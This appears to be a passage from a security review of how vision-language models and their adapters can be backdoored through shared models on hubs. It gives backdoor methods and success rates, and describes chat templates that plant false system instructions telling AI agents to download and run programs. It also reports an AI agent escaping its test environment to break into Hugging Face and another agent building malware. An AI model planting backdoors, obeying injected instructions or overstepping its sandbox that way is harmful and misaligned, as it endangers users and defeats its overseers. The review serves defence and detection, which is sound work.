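W′x = Wx + s₁ · B₁A₁x + s₂ · B₂A₂x

where s₁ and s₂ are scaling factors. Suppose the first adapter is useful and the second contains a backdoor. If B₂A₂x is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present, the merged model does the useful job until someone presents the trigger. Real models are less tidy. They stack dozens of these layers, and a change in one alters the input to the next, so the adapters can interfere with each other.

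### One backdoor for many adapters

How much merged adapters interfere with each other matters to an attacker who wants to spread a backdoor widely. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRATK* that backdoor research is often criticized because no one has a reason to download a stranger's model when reputable developers give theirs away. People do have a reason to download an adapter that is good at a particular task, but training one for each of thousands of tasks would take a great deal of work. They therefore trained a backdoor adapter once and merged it into useful adapters, as an attacker could do with adapters shared by others.

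All their tests used text models. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to answer. Simple merging was unreliable, and on one set of tasks the backdoor worked only 55% of the time on average. It worked much better when they applied the backdoor adapter only to the model's *feed-forward layers*, which process each word separately, and not to the attention layers, which move information between words. In one test, removing the feed-forward part of a backdoor adapter cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, while removing any other part made no difference.

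The table gives average results for the improved method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Task | Score with the useful adapter alone | Score after merging | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
| Short programming tasks | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |

The programming adapter lost a fifth of its score, and on a Mistral model it lost more than two fifths, falling from 34.3 to 19.7. A programmer who tried the merged adapter might discard it. The original adapter would still be on the hub and work better, so the attacker also has to give people a reason to choose the copy. *JailbreakLoRA*, which concerns shared adapters for language models, likewise describes the attack and the useful tasks as interfering with each other during training.

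Some merged adapters would also stand out because they change an unusual combination of layers. Many shared adapters change only certain attention layers, and adding feed-forward layers to these gives a combination typically found in fewer than ten honest adapters. A hub could therefore flag it without rejecting many honest uploads. Liu and colleagues addressed this with a version that changes all the usual layers, which worked about as well on the Llama model.

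An attacker with one target in mind doesn't need merging. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an earlier version of the work, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added poisoned examples equal to 1–2% of an adapter's ordinary training data. An adapter for mathematics then mentioned Amazon in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, while its mathematics score barely changed. Deleting the adapter's feed-forward weights cut that rate to 35% and left the mathematics score intact. A user could delete these weights from any adapter as a precaution, but the backdoor might partly survive, as it did here, and another adapter might lose its useful skill as well.

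### Fifteen to twenty-five bad examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor an adapter. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5, a text model, into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. Lelle trained each adapter on 546 clean examples plus a few poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was a malicious prompt that followed a citation of an internet standard, RFC 8472, and was labeled "harmless". The table gives the share of malicious prompts that the filter labeled harmless when the citation came first. Some figures come from a single run and others are averages of three.

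| Poisoned examples | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The attack consistently succeeded more than 90% of the time once the data included 23 poisoned examples (about 4%) for the smaller model, or 15 (2.7%) for the larger one. With fewer, the results depended heavily on chance. With five poisoned examples, success on the larger model ranged from 3% to 58%, depending on which examples Lelle's software picked and on the random starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% or higher throughout, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

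These thresholds hardly constrain someone who publishes a poisoned adapter, because the publisher can add as much poison as necessary and upload the best of several runs. They matter more when an honest person trains an adapter on data that somebody else has poisoned. The thresholds are somewhat lower than the roughly fifty poisoned examples in other fine-tuning experiments, but Lelle's clean set was also small and stayed fixed at 546 examples, so the effect of the number of poisoned examples can't be separated from the effect of their share.

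### Triggers that nobody planned

The adapters also responded to citations that weren't in their training data. Lelle trained them on a single RFC, but after training with 50 poisoned examples, citing other RFCs let through 96% of malicious prompts. Citing other standards in the same format, such as ISO 27001, let through only 17%. The model had evidently learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number.

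A small Llama model learned a worse cue, the first word of the citation, "per". When malicious prompts followed a phrase beginning with "per" in lower case, 90% got through. An attacker can't fully choose what the trigger will be, and a backdoor that responds to such a common word may go off by accident and be discovered. A longer trigger made of everyday words worked less often, in 79% of tests with 25 poisoned examples, but none of the other kinds of phrase that Lelle tried set off the backdoor.

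A visual trigger could spread in the same way. A model trained to react to a round green sticker might react to any green circle, including the logo on a kettle. The claims company would then see payments it couldn't explain, and the attacker would probably lose the backdoor.

### Two ways to test an adapter

Unplanned triggers help a defender too, because a test phrase only has to resemble the real trigger. Lelle put 21 different phrases in front of malicious prompts and measured the share r_p that got through with each phrase p. The test looks for one phrase that works much better than the average:

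gap = max(r_p) − mean(r_p)

A clean adapter scored 0.02 and a strongly backdoored one scored 0.70. For the smaller model, 30 of the 34 adapters were poisoned. The test separated these from the clean ones perfectly as long as the list included other RFCs, even if it lacked the exact trigger. Without any RFCs on the list, the test caught 25 of the 30 and flagged no clean adapters. The five it missed had weak backdoors. The test failed entirely on the trigger made of everyday words when the list contained nothing like it.

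The other test doesn't run the model. For each of the 196 places where the adapter changes the base model, it measures the size of the change, adjusted for the size of the matrix:

n = ‖BA‖_F / √(d_in · d_out)

Here ‖BA‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA, and d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. In the smaller model, n varied more from place to place in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. The calculation takes under a second on an ordinary processor and doesn't require guessing the trigger.

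This didn't carry over to the seven-billion-parameter model. A standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 1 to 0.65 because differences in the random starting weights obscured the effect of the poison. The perfect score on the smaller model was also weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the 34 adapters were clean, and the highest clean value was within 1% of the lowest poisoned one. The cutoff for the test with phrases did work on the larger model without adjustment.

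Lelle tested neither method on a VLM. The claims company could try a version of the phrase test by adding stickers, patches and logos to a hundred old photographs and checking whether any of them changes the model's decisions. But an image trigger can have any shape, colour or texture, or be a faint pattern over the whole picture, so a list of 21 guesses would cover very few of the possibilities.

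### An image generator's "cool car"

Adapters are especially popular for image generators, and *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2026) planted backdoors in several for Stable Diffusion. With one of these adapters, the model draws a car when a user asks for a car, but a cat when the user asks for a "cool car". An ordinary adapter trained on data that was 30% poisoned did what the attacker wanted only about 5% of the time. The two requests are so alike that a small adapter struggles to learn different responses to them.

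The researchers solved this by changing the goal of the training as well as the data. Their method, MasqLoRA, adjusts T, the part of the generator that turns text into numbers, so that

T_adapted("cool car") ≈ T_original("cat")

The generator then treats "cool car" as another name for a cat. Success, as judged by an AI model, rose to 99.8% on one version of Stable Diffusion and 99.6% on another, and ordinary requests produced pictures almost as faithful as before. The jump from 5% to over 99% shows how much an attacker gains by running the training, since someone who only contributes data can't change the training goal.

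These figures don't apply to a VLM, which produces text from pictures rather than pictures from text. An adapter of this kind could still affect the claims company if the company used an image generator to make training pictures of damaged violins. An attacker would do better with faint patterns like those that Lu and colleagues planted, because anyone would notice a picture of a cat in the violin data.

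### Backdoors planted in finished VLMs

VLM adapters can hold a backdoor, as the adapters in Fu and colleagues' poisoned teachers did. None of the studies described here repeats the *LoRATK* experiment with VLMs, so it is unclear how well a visual backdoor would survive merging with another adapter.

An attacker may not need to change the language model. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained only the connector of BLIP-2, an open VLM, and froze the encoder and the language model. It added a 20-by-20-pixel patch, less than 0.8% of the picture, to some of the training images and inserted a chosen word, sentence or web address into their captions. The finished model described pictures with the patch correctly but added the planted text. Across BLIP-2 and two similar VLMs, this worked in 96% to 99.7% of tests. Here the backdoor was in the connector, but attackers can also put one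 in the encoder or the language model.

With ordinary training, the model sometimes repeated the planted text or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon". To keep the rest of the caption accurate, the researchers added a training term that rewards the model when its internal representation of each word stays close to that of the correct word. A fluent, accurate description with one extra sentence is less likely to arouse suspicion than a caption about something else. The claims company's form would still describe the kettle correctly, with an error only in the decision.

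TrojVLM's attacker has the model's original fine-tuning data, which an outsider usually doesn't. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), from much the same group, introduced VLOOD, an attack that doesn't need that data. It starts from a finished model and uses 3,000 image-text pairs from a different public dataset, plus a poisoned copy of each pair. Ordinary training on these pairs planted the backdoor easily but also damaged the model, which added the planted text to 63% of its captions for pictures without the patch.

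VLOOD trains against a combined penalty:

L = (1 − λ) · (L_clean + L_keep) + λ · (L_poison + L_meaning)

L_clean and L_poison are the usual penalties for errors on the clean and poisoned examples. L_keep grows when the model's probabilities on clean pictures depart from those of the original model, which acts as a teacher. L_meaning helps keep the text for patched pictures faithful to the image. The weight λ changes during training to favour whichever kind of example the model handles worse.

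After this training, the planted text appeared in over 99% of captions for pictures with the patch and in none for pictures without it. Captions of ordinary pictures were about as good as before, but accuracy in answering questions about them fell from 45.0% to 39.4% on one test and from 66.1% to 60.9% on another. A user could notice this drop in an altered copy of a well-known model by comparing its scores with the original's, but not in a stranger's new model, which has no original.

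The attack also evaded two filters for poisoned training examples, one of which detected only 3.57% of them. Evading these filters hardly matters in practice, because someone who downloads only the weights has no training examples to filter.

### A picture in place of a trigger word

*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a picture can set off a backdoor that an attacker planted using text alone, an attack the paper calls backdoor infection. This weakens the claims company's protection against trigger words, which came from writing the question itself and accepting only photographs from claimants.

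The attack exploits the way most VLMs combine their inputs. Because the language model receives pictures in the same numerical form as words, part of a picture can resemble the trigger word, and the model may then react as though the word were in the question. The attacker therefore looks for a small change δ to a picture x such that, for some position i in the connector's output,

P(E(x + δ))ᵢ ≈ t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

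E is the vision encoder, P is the connector, and t is the list of numbers that represents the trigger word. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. To find δ, the attacker needs to know the model's weights and the trigger word, but doesn't change the model or poison any pictures.

The researchers planted 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour in each of 13 VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. They then compared the image trigger with the original word using the score

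(a_image − a_none) / (a_word − a_none)

where each a is the share of tests that produced the planted behaviour with the image trigger, the word or no trigger. A score of 1 means that the image worked as well as the word. Most scores were above zero and some were above 1. In many of these tests, however, the team appears to have replaced some of the picture's features directly with those of the trigger word. A claimant can only send pixels.

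The team searched for actual pixel changes on eight backdoored models, using a hundred photographs for each, and had some success on five. The search worked for all the photographs on one of these models, for 83% and 48% on two others, and for 4% on the remaining two. An ordinary search, which ignores the trigger word and looks for any change that produces the planted behaviour, worked on three of the eight models. Someone who has the weights can therefore sometimes force the same output without using the backdoor, though this usually takes much more computation per step.

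### What this means for a VLM built on a community model

A builder might take a language model that a stranger has fine-tuned and add an encoder and a connector to it, much as LLaVA does with Vicuna. If backdoor infection works on the finished VLM, a trigger word hidden in that language model can do harm even in a product where users can't type.

Whether a backdoored language model compromises a VLM built on it depends on whether the backdoor survives the VLM's training. Wang and colleagues planted their backdoors in finished VLMs, so their experiments don't answer this. The further training might weaken the backdoor, as later clean data did in Souly and colleagues' tests on a text model. But Lelle cites an experiment in which backdoors in language models survived standard safety training. Someone could test this by planting a text backdoor in a language model, building a VLM on it in the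 usual way and trying the trigger word again.

Fine-tuning a downloaded VLM in private may not protect the claims company, even though an attacker wouldn't have the final weights. The search for an image trigger relies mainly on the encoder and the connector, which stay identical to the public version if the company freezes both and trains an adapter only on the language model. An attacker could then prepare pictures on the public model and send them in with claims, but couldn't check beforehand that they work. Compressing or resizing each photograph might spoil the faint changes the attacker made, as it did with some other attacks.

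Some VLMs instead keep the picture's features separate and let the language model access them through dedicated layers, a design called cross-attention. Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that this design resists the attack better, although it can reduce a model's performance.

### How many people might download one?

The available counts mostly concern text models and image generators. Liu and colleagues found more than 36,000 results for "LoRA" on Hugging Face. In May 2025, four popular text models had 4,543 shared adapters between them, about 95% of them LoRA adapters. A year later, Lelle put the number of LoRA adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands. The difference between Liu and colleagues' count and Lelle's doesn't measure growth, because a search for "LoRA" misses many adapters without the term in their names. For image generators, Lyu and colleagues report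 that a single popular adapter on Civitai, an adapter-sharing site, can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.

These figures don't include a separate count of VLM adapters. Each of the four text models had between 848 and 1,909 adapters. If a popular VLM attracted a tenth as many, it would have about 85 to 190, for tasks ranging from reading receipts to describing X-rays. The claims company might find two or three that deal with damaged goods, or none. An attacker who published one could expect few downloads, but its users would match the intended victims much more closely than the users of a popular adapter for drawing cars.

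Download counts also overstate the danger, since many people try an adapter once and delete it. The claims company has little reason to take even that risk, because it can get the base model from its official developer and cheaply train an adapter on its own claims. A stranger's adapter would save it very little unless the adapter had skills that the company's own data can't teach.

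## What attacks have been found on model hubs?

A stranger's damage-assessment model might contain a backdoor, but downloading it could also compromise the claims company's computers before the model assesses any damage. Besides weights, a download from a model hub usually includes configuration files, a template for formatting conversations and sometimes program code, and its name may suggest a trustworthy developer. Attackers have misused all of these on Hugging Face, mostly to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. None of the cases described here involves a VLM with a backdoor trained into its weights.

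### Weight files that run code

Many older checkpoints use pickle, a general-purpose format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can include instructions that the computer runs while loading it, so opening what looks like a set of weights can give an attacker control of the machine. Heise's *Hugging Face* describes two models of this kind found by the security firm ReversingLabs. They opened a *reverse shell*, a connection through which an outsider can operate the computer.

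In another scan, the security firm JFrog flagged about a hundred suspicious models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Around a fifth of them opened a reverse shell. The total may overstate the number of attacks, because JFrog thought other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models.

Malware on model hubs can be very poorly disguised. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported a supposed language model that had no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Even the smallest real Qwen2 model is tens of thousands of times larger, so the file size alone should have made people suspicious. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

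Safetensors, a newer format, removes this risk by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. However, it covers only the weights file, and a model may come with other files that run code.

### Code that comes with the model

A new kind of model may need calculations that standard loading software doesn't include, so its developer supplies them in Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which many legitimate models require.

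In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports that the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories that relied on this setting. The attacker began publishing them in September 2026 from seven accounts, under names that suggested small Qwen2 models for testing. The likely victims were people who run AI models on their own servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as part of the operating system, and some versions also opened a reverse shell.

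Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the attack because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for what the Python code would do. Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face then removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Some people evidently ran the code, because Pluto's researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The researchers estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That is not much for a campaign whose most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, so most downloads probably didn't lead to lasting infections.

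An AI agent appears to have carried out another campaign. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested a fake Llama model on 24 November 2026. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine, and the program posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face. JFrog hasn't identified the person who directed the agent.

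The fake Llama could deliver an attack through its Python files, two pickle files or its chat template. PyTorch, which normally opens such files, has blocked this kind of pickle attack by default since version 2.6. The Transformers library blocks the template attack, but some other server software doesn't. Neither protection helps a user who has agreed to run the model's Python files.

Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that had no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data stolen from real victims.

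### When the loading software is at fault

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reported that Pluto disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library on 4 June 2026. The flaw let a model run an attacker's code even when the user had turned off trust_remote_code, the setting that allows code supplied with a model to run. The attacker only had to alter the configuration file, which the library reads whenever it loads a model.

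SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Underhill's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists cloud credentials and other access keys among the things an attacker could have reached. Using the safetensors format would not have helped, because the malicious code wasn't in the weights. A company would lose much less to a flaw like this if it tried unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or internet connection.

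Datasets can exploit loading software too. The malicious dataset behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used two flaws. One exposed the contents of private files on the server, including access keys, and the other allowed code from a template in the dataset's configuration to run. Hugging Face has since fixed both.

### Did the July intruder alter any models?

Eleven days after first disclosing the attack, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had been testing how well an AI agent could find and exploit software flaws. The agent escaped from its test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions, and broke in to steal them.

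Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions over four and a half days. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the incident, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, not just one.

There is no public evidence that the intruding agent altered anyone's model or dataset. Hugging Face first reported finding no tampering on 16 July, while it was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data. By 27 July it had concluded that the agent had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The agent also used datasets to carry information out of the company's systems, but these were its own new uploads, not altered copies of other people's work.

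These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and Dubach points out their limits in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. For example, Hugging Face found no unauthorised package in its software releases and no database changes from the servers it examined, but neither finding proves that the intruder couldn't have made such changes.

Tampering is less likely because an agent looking for test answers had nothing to gain from altering a VLM. A developer who downloaded a checkpoint before 9 July can check for tampering without relying on Hugging Face's investigation, by comparing that copy's hash with the hash of the file now on the hub.

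### Borrowed names and false popularity

Most hostile uploads don't require a break-in, because a familiar name attracts downloads. The AI-run campaign used the names of Llama and Mistral models, and Pluto's attacker used Qwen2's. In May 2026, HiddenLayer reported the imitation OpenAI model that had seemed popular. According to Claw Times, most of the 667 accounts that liked it appear to have been created automatically, and the attacker may also have inflated the download count.

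Attackers can also use pages on a model hub to spread malware without involving a model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) covers a JFrog report from 1 December 2026 on 3,501 Spaces (apps that users host on Hugging Face) that advertised cheats for computer games and led visitors to malware. The accounts behind them also had 201 model repositories, some with the same advertisements and others empty. JFrog described no altered models. It found that the Spaces belonged to 175 older accounts and that attackers had probably hijacked some of these accounts, so an account's age is not a reliable sign of who is using it now.

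### Chat templates and programs hidden behind the weights

A *chat template* is a small program that prepares a conversation for a language model. The model reads one continuous text, so before each reply the template joins the system's instructions, the user's messages and any earlier answers, and marks where each begins. For a VLM, it also marks where the picture belongs. Because it is a program, the template can follow rules, such as adding a sentence whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user never sees the added sentence in the chat window.

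On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for hostile templates and hidden programs. Düzgün (2026) reports five malicious models in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. All five were in GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. A GGUF file stores both the model's weights and its chat template.

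Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, and each had a Windows program hidden after the last of the weights. Loading software reads only the parts of a GGUF file listed in the file's index, so it ignored the program and the models behaved normally. Four days after the account's first uploads, the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a line for the user to copy and run. Running that line would start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and let an outsider control the computer.

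The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted people who let AI agents run commands on their computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that when a user's message contained the words "What is", the templates inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a program. This works like a backdoor with a trigger phrase, but the attacker didn't have to train anything, because the model follows the planted instruction as it would any other.

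Düzgün's title overstates the harm, since the post notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading the models also caused no harm on its own. A victim had to run the line that a Mir2k model printed or let an agent using a timdedid model run commands. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the altered template that would have prompted them to start it.

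The scan's result of five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, doesn't measure the rate of malicious models on the hub. The scan looked for hostile templates and extra data in GGUF files, so it wouldn't have counted the disguised Python code that Pluto found. It also didn't test for learned backdoors. Düzgün's software analysed 572,184 templates and the layout of the files without running any model, so it would have passed a VLM trained to approve every claim with a green sticker.

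Antivirus software and pickle-file scanners had not flagged the five models. Hugging Face disabled the models after the report, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another public source of models (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

A hostile template could also make the claims company's model give wrong answers without attacking any computer. The template doesn't receive the picture, so it can't detect a green sticker itself, but it could add an instruction for the model to follow when the picture shows the sticker or one brand of suitcase. Nobody appears to have reported such a case. The company could prevent this attack fairly easily, because an engineer can read the template and replace it with the official one for the same base model. The company should then keep using the version it checked, since Mir2k's templates were harmless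 when the attacker first uploaded the models.

The choice of file format determines which of these attacks are possible:

| Format | What happens when someone loads it | Where an attacker can still hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | It can run code, unless the loading software blocks it | In the file itself, or in Python files and templates supplied with it |
| GGUF | The software reads the weights and the template | In the template, or after the weights |
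| Safetensors | The software reads the weights and rejects a file with unexplained extra data | In Python files and templates supplied with it |

None of the three formats protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

### A backdoor in the model's design

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a few lines added to the Python files supplied with a VLM can give it a backdoor without changing the original weights. This attack would be less obvious than stealing passwords. The researchers kept the altered models in a private repository, so this is a laboratory result, not an attack found in circulation.

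A language model processes its input in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, to the next. The added code changes the representation after one chosen layer:

φ̃ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) + s · T(x)

Here x is the input, φᵢ(x) is the normal representation after layer i, and φ̃ᵢ(x) is what the next layer receives. T(x) is 1 if the trigger word is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The *steering vector*, s, is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Without the trigger, the code adds zero and the model works as before.

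To find s, the attacker runs the model on two groups of examples and compares the average representations:

s = λ · (μ_A − μ_B)

μ_A is the average over examples that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, such as refusing to answer, and μ_B is the average over ordinary examples. The factor λ sets how strongly the model is pushed towards the attacker's behaviour. The attack needs no poisoned training data, and a few dozen examples in each group were enough, so it takes almost no computing.

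Briglia and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with three planted behaviours. In the first test, when the question contained the trigger, LLaVA refused at least 98.7% of harmless requests and Qwen3-VL refused all of them. In the second, both models called every harmful picture harmless. In the third, the word "car" made them identify other makes as BMWs almost every time. This third behaviour is closest to what a dishonest suitcase manufacturer would want.

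Accuracy without the trigger didn't change, so a benchmark can't reveal this kind of backdoor unless its test questions contain the trigger. The trigger for refusals was the everyday word "image", which would have soon appeared in a test question, but an attacker could choose a much rarer trigger.

The method also worked on image generators and an image-search model, but less cleanly. For a set of everyday captions, the trigger raised the share of violent pictures from almost nothing to 27% with one generator and to 91% with another. In the search model, it raised the share of women among the top results for queries about men from 15% to 65%. But the model then ranked the right picture first only 12% of the time, down from 35%, so users would probably notice a problem.

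The trigger must be in the text, so a claimant who sends only a photograph couldn't set it off. The picture attack in *Under the Skin* probably wouldn't help, because this code checks the words of the input rather than the numbers that represent them inside the model. An attacker could presumably write code that looks for a visual trigger, but Briglia and colleagues didn't try that.

Fine-tuning wouldn't remove the backdoor, because it changes the model's weights, not the code. It might make the steering vector less effective by changing the layers around it, though a small adapter seems unlikely to change them enough.

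Few attackers may want to use an architectural backdoor. Someone who can get a company to run their Python code can usually steal its passwords straight away, and the attackers described so far preferred quick money. The backdoor makes more sense against a company that runs its models on a locked-down server, where an attacker can't send stolen data out but the model's decisions still matter. It also contains nothing that malware scanners normally look for.

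### Fourteen programmers and one discovery

Briglia and colleagues also tested whether people would notice the added code. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, and gave each a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The added lines made up 1–1.5% of each altered file and used ordinary arithmetic instead of an obvious check for the trigger.

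The participants first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, without knowing that any file might be malicious. Eight chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten the backdoored BLIP, usually for reasons such as coding style. None of them raised a security concern. The researchers then told them there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would work and gave them five more minutes. One person found it in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found it in BLIP. Several participants suspected harmless lines instead.

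Five minutes is not long for files of this kind, and 14 people are too few for a reliable detection rate, as Briglia and colleagues acknowledge. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because participants were given the right files, which someone checking a download would have to find first.

Rather than read every line of a model's code, developers can load the weights with official code, which Transformers includes for LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. The altered version then never runs. If a model needs its own code, an engineer can compare it with the nearest official version and read only the differences. This helps less with a completely new design, which has no trusted version to compare against. Refusing all custom code would exclude some reputable models, such as Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM that requires it.

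### Looking for a sudden turn between layers

The paper's abstract promises an audit of the code that comes with a model, but the tool that Briglia and colleagues built monitors the running model instead. For each input, it measures how similar each layer's representation is to the next:

ψ(x) = [cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_{L−1}, φ_L)]

L is the number of layers, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Representations normally change fairly regularly from layer to layer, but the steering vector causes a sudden shift at one layer. The researchers trained an anomaly detector on the layer-to-layer patterns of clean inputs alone, so a defender wouldn't need to know the trigger.

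The detector caught all 500 triggered requests to Qwen3-VL and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of clean ones. For BLIP, it caught 92.4% of triggered requests and raised a false alarm on 9.9% of clean ones. It can also identify the word that contributed most to an alarm, which for Qwen3-VL was the trigger in 499 of the 500 cases. An engineer could then remove that word and see whether the model's answer changes.

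Even at the lower false-alarm rate, if the claims company processed 1,000 claims a day, it would get about 26 false alarms daily and perhaps one real alarm a year. The detector also doesn't work with a hosted model, because the company can't read the model's representations. Briglia and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about the detector could spread the push over several layers so that no single step looks unusual, but they didn't test this.

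### What the cases prove about access

Attackers do publish hostile models on a public hub, and people do download them, as many laboratory studies assume:

| Reported | Posed as | What was hostile | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, by halaali198 | A Qwen2 model | A pickle file | 108 in three days |
| May 2026, by HiddenLayer | An OpenAI model | Program code | 244,000, possibly inflated |
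| October 2026, by Pluto Security | Small Qwen2 models | Python code supplied with the model | More than 32,000 |
| November 2026, by JFrog | Llama and Mistral models | Python code, pickle files and a template | No figure given |
| November 2026, by Düzgün | "Uncensored" models, most with Qwen in their names | Templates and hidden programs | 2,807 by 28 November |

None of the attackers needed special access to Hugging Face. They opened accounts, or perhaps hijacked existing ones, and uploaded files that the automatic scanners mostly failed to flag. An AI agent carried out one of the attacks, which suggests that the skill required is falling.

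The download counts can overstate the harm, because attackers can inflate them and security researchers download suspicious models for study. Pluto's nine mining machines are better evidence of harm than any download count, because they show that the code ran on somebody's equipment.

These cases are weaker evidence of whether a company would adopt a stranger's VLM for its daily work. Several of the fake models had no weights, so a user would have found at once that they couldn't answer a question. That didn't matter to an attacker who needed the code to run only once, but a learned backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the victim keeps using the model.

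The "uncensored" models, which somebody has altered to refuse fewer requests, attract users because official developers rarely offer such versions, so people who want one have to rely on strangers. A specialised VLM might attract users for a similar reason.

None of these public cases involves a backdoor in the weights of a VLM or its adapter, though researchers have planted such backdoors in the laboratory. The scans that found these cases checked for malicious code, templates and hidden data, so they would have missed a learned backdoor.

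## Could a developer detect the poison before deployment?

A developer can find malicious code by reading a model's chat template and Python files, but finding a learned backdoor requires examining the training data or testing how the finished model behaves.

### Checking one pair at a time

The most basic check is to look at each picture and read its text. This should catch most dirty-label poison, but not clean-label poison, because its text correctly describes what the reviewer sees.

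Reviewers sometimes miss dirty-label poison too. A caption may describe the picture accurately and then add one planted sentence, which a tired reviewer could skim past. A false "no damage" label is hard to spot when the damage is a hairline crack. A dataset with a million examples is also too large for people to read in full.

For large datasets, developers often use a CLIP model to score how well each picture matches its text, and discard the pairs that match worst. Li and colleagues tested their own filter, TraceGuard, on 19 attacks and compared it with the CLIP filter and several others. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter removed.

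| Attack | Image-text similarity | A VLM judges whether picture and text agree | Outlier check | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan (dirty-label) | 97% | 86% | 9% | 100% |
| TrojVLM (correct caption plus planted text) | 7% | 18% | 4% | 100% |
| Shadowcast (clean-label) | 0% | 14% | 50% | 100% |
| CBV (clean-label) | 8% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| Clean examples removed, average of all 19 attacks | 5% | 23% | 4% | 5% |

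The similarity filter works well on VL-Trojan's false answers, but against TrojVLM and CBV it did only about as well as removing examples at random would have. Against Shadowcast it did worse than random removal would have, because it removed 5% of the clean pairs and none of the poisoned ones.

### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

TraceGuard relies on the fact that poison has to push the model in the same direction many times. The poisoned examples therefore tend to have something in common, even if each looks normal. One of its six measures finds the ten pictures most similar to a given picture and asks whether their texts are also similar:

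S(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} cos(tᵢ, tⱼ)

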